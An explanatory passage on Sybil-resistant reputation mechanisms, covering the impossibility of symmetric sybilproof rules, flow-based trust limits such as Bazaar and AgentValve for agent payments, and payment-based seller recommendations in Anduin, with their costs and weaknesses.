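Some reputation systems try to make extra identities useless, so that nobody has to detect them. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) studies rules that score each member of a network based on who trusts whom. A rule is *sybilproof* if nobody can gain by adding identities, and *symmetric* if scores depend only on the shape of the network, not on members' names. The paper proves that no symmetric rule is sybilproof.

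An attacker can use its own identities to build a copy of the whole honest network. A symmetric rule scores members only by their position in the network, so it must give the copy of the most trusted member the same score as the original. Averages, counts of endorsements and most public rankings are symmetric.

Asymmetric rules avoid this problem by measuring trust from a particular starting point, such as the person asking. The attacker can copy the starting point, but nobody will measure trust from the copy. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which asymmetric rules based on paths or flows through the network are sybilproof.

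Suppose the bakery trusts the mill with up to $50, and the mill trusts a haulier with up to $30. The bakery can then trust the haulier with up to $30 through the mill. The *maximum flow* between two parties is the most that all the paths between them can carry together, and it cannot exceed the total capacity of any set of links that separates them. *Bazaar*, by Post, Shah and Mislove, uses this idea to judge sellers on online marketplaces by the network of past successful transactions. Like SybilGuard, the method relies on a narrow connection between honest users and fakes, but it doesn't need to decide who is fake.

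*AgentValve*, published in October 2026, applies the idea to payments between agents. Suppose honest agents trust an attacker's group through two links of $10 each. The attacker can create 10,000 identities and link them to one another with $1,000 each, but every payment to the group still has to cross one of the two original links. A simple flow check could still approve up to $20 for each of the 10,000 identities separately. AgentValve therefore reserves capacity along the path when it admits a payment. If the buyer is satisfied, the capacity becomes available again and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount paid. If the buyer complains, the capacity is permanently lost.

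In simulations with up to 10,000 fakes, the amount that honest agents could lose stayed constant, whereas under two rules based on counting ratings it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. This follows from the mathematics, so the simulations mainly confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly.

The guarantee limits only what honest agents can lose at any one moment, so a patient attacker can take more over time. A seller might pay a $10 entry fee, which gives it $10 of capacity, and then serve ten customers well at $10 each. Without using any fake identities, it now has up to $110 of capacity to abuse. If its victims don't notice the fraud before the deadline for complaints, the seller regains the capacity and can cheat them again.

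Attackers can also pose as buyers and complain about good service, which destroys trust between honest agents along the payment's path. *AgentValve* limits this damage to a multiple of what the attackers have paid honest agents (five, if paths have at most six links). Attackers can also tie up capacity by leaving payments unresolved until the deadline, and the proposal has no complete remedy for this yet.

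The system also has drawbacks for honest agents. In a trust network of 1,055 agents built from Ethereum transactions, only half of 100 attempted payments went through, even with the most generous limits shown for that network. Another 44% were impossible because there wasn't enough trust between the two parties. In a much denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, all of them could go through, so the system would suit a mature market better than today's. Admitting a common payment also costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum.

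That fee exceeds many of the payments it would protect. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 million payments over x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services, and found a median payment of one cent. Its design needs no reservation because it only recommends sellers and uses past payments.

Suppose the bakery and a café both buy from the mill, and the café also buys from a packaging supplier. This gives the bakery a reason to consider that supplier. The smallest of the three payments limits the strength of the recommendation. If the bakery has paid the mill $50, and the café has paid the mill $20 and the supplier $80, the limit is $20. An attacker who wants to pose as the café can pay a supplier they control any amount and get the money back, apart from fees. But they also have to pay the mill, and they don't get that money back.

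Ramji and colleagues tested a relaxed version of this rule on 813 buyers. For 23.6% of them, the top-ranked seller was the one they chose next, compared with 3.7% when sellers were ranked by number of customers. To manipulate the ratings, a simulated attacker had to spend 20% as much as the targeted buyers had spent. If the system had only counted customers in common, 0.9% would have been enough.

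A fifth of the buyers' spending may still be a small amount. The average buyer in the whole dataset spent only about $37 in 157 days, and 20% of that is about $7.50. The attacker also receives the goods it pays for, such as the mill's flour. Finally, the method assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers a buyer already uses, so a buyer who has been fooled once is less protected against the next recommendation.

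Newcomers do badly under all these designs. A buyer with no payment history gets no recommendations from *Anduin*, and a seller needs paying customers before it can appear in any. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites Friedman and Resnick's argument that when pseudonyms are easy to create, everyone has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. AgentValve applies this distrust by charging an entry fee. The fee buys an equal amount of capacity, so splitting it among many identities gains nothing.

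Someone must also choose the agents that hand out this first capacity, and AgentValve assumes that these agents are honest. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) conjectures that such a choice is unavoidable, because no reputation system can be general, resistant to Sybil attacks and free of trusted parties at once.

Markets can sometimes tolerate a few fake identities without any network of trust. For the market mechanism described earlier, Nag showed that under smoothness assumptions, prices move at most in proportion to the size of the Sybil invasion. This bound protects a large market from a small cluster.

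Flow limits, like the ranked lists that Alvisi and colleagues recommend, work better for a bakery choosing a supplier than for a public vote. The bakery and the café can reach different answers about D, but a vote needs one answer for everyone, so somebody has to decide whose point of view to use when measuring trust.
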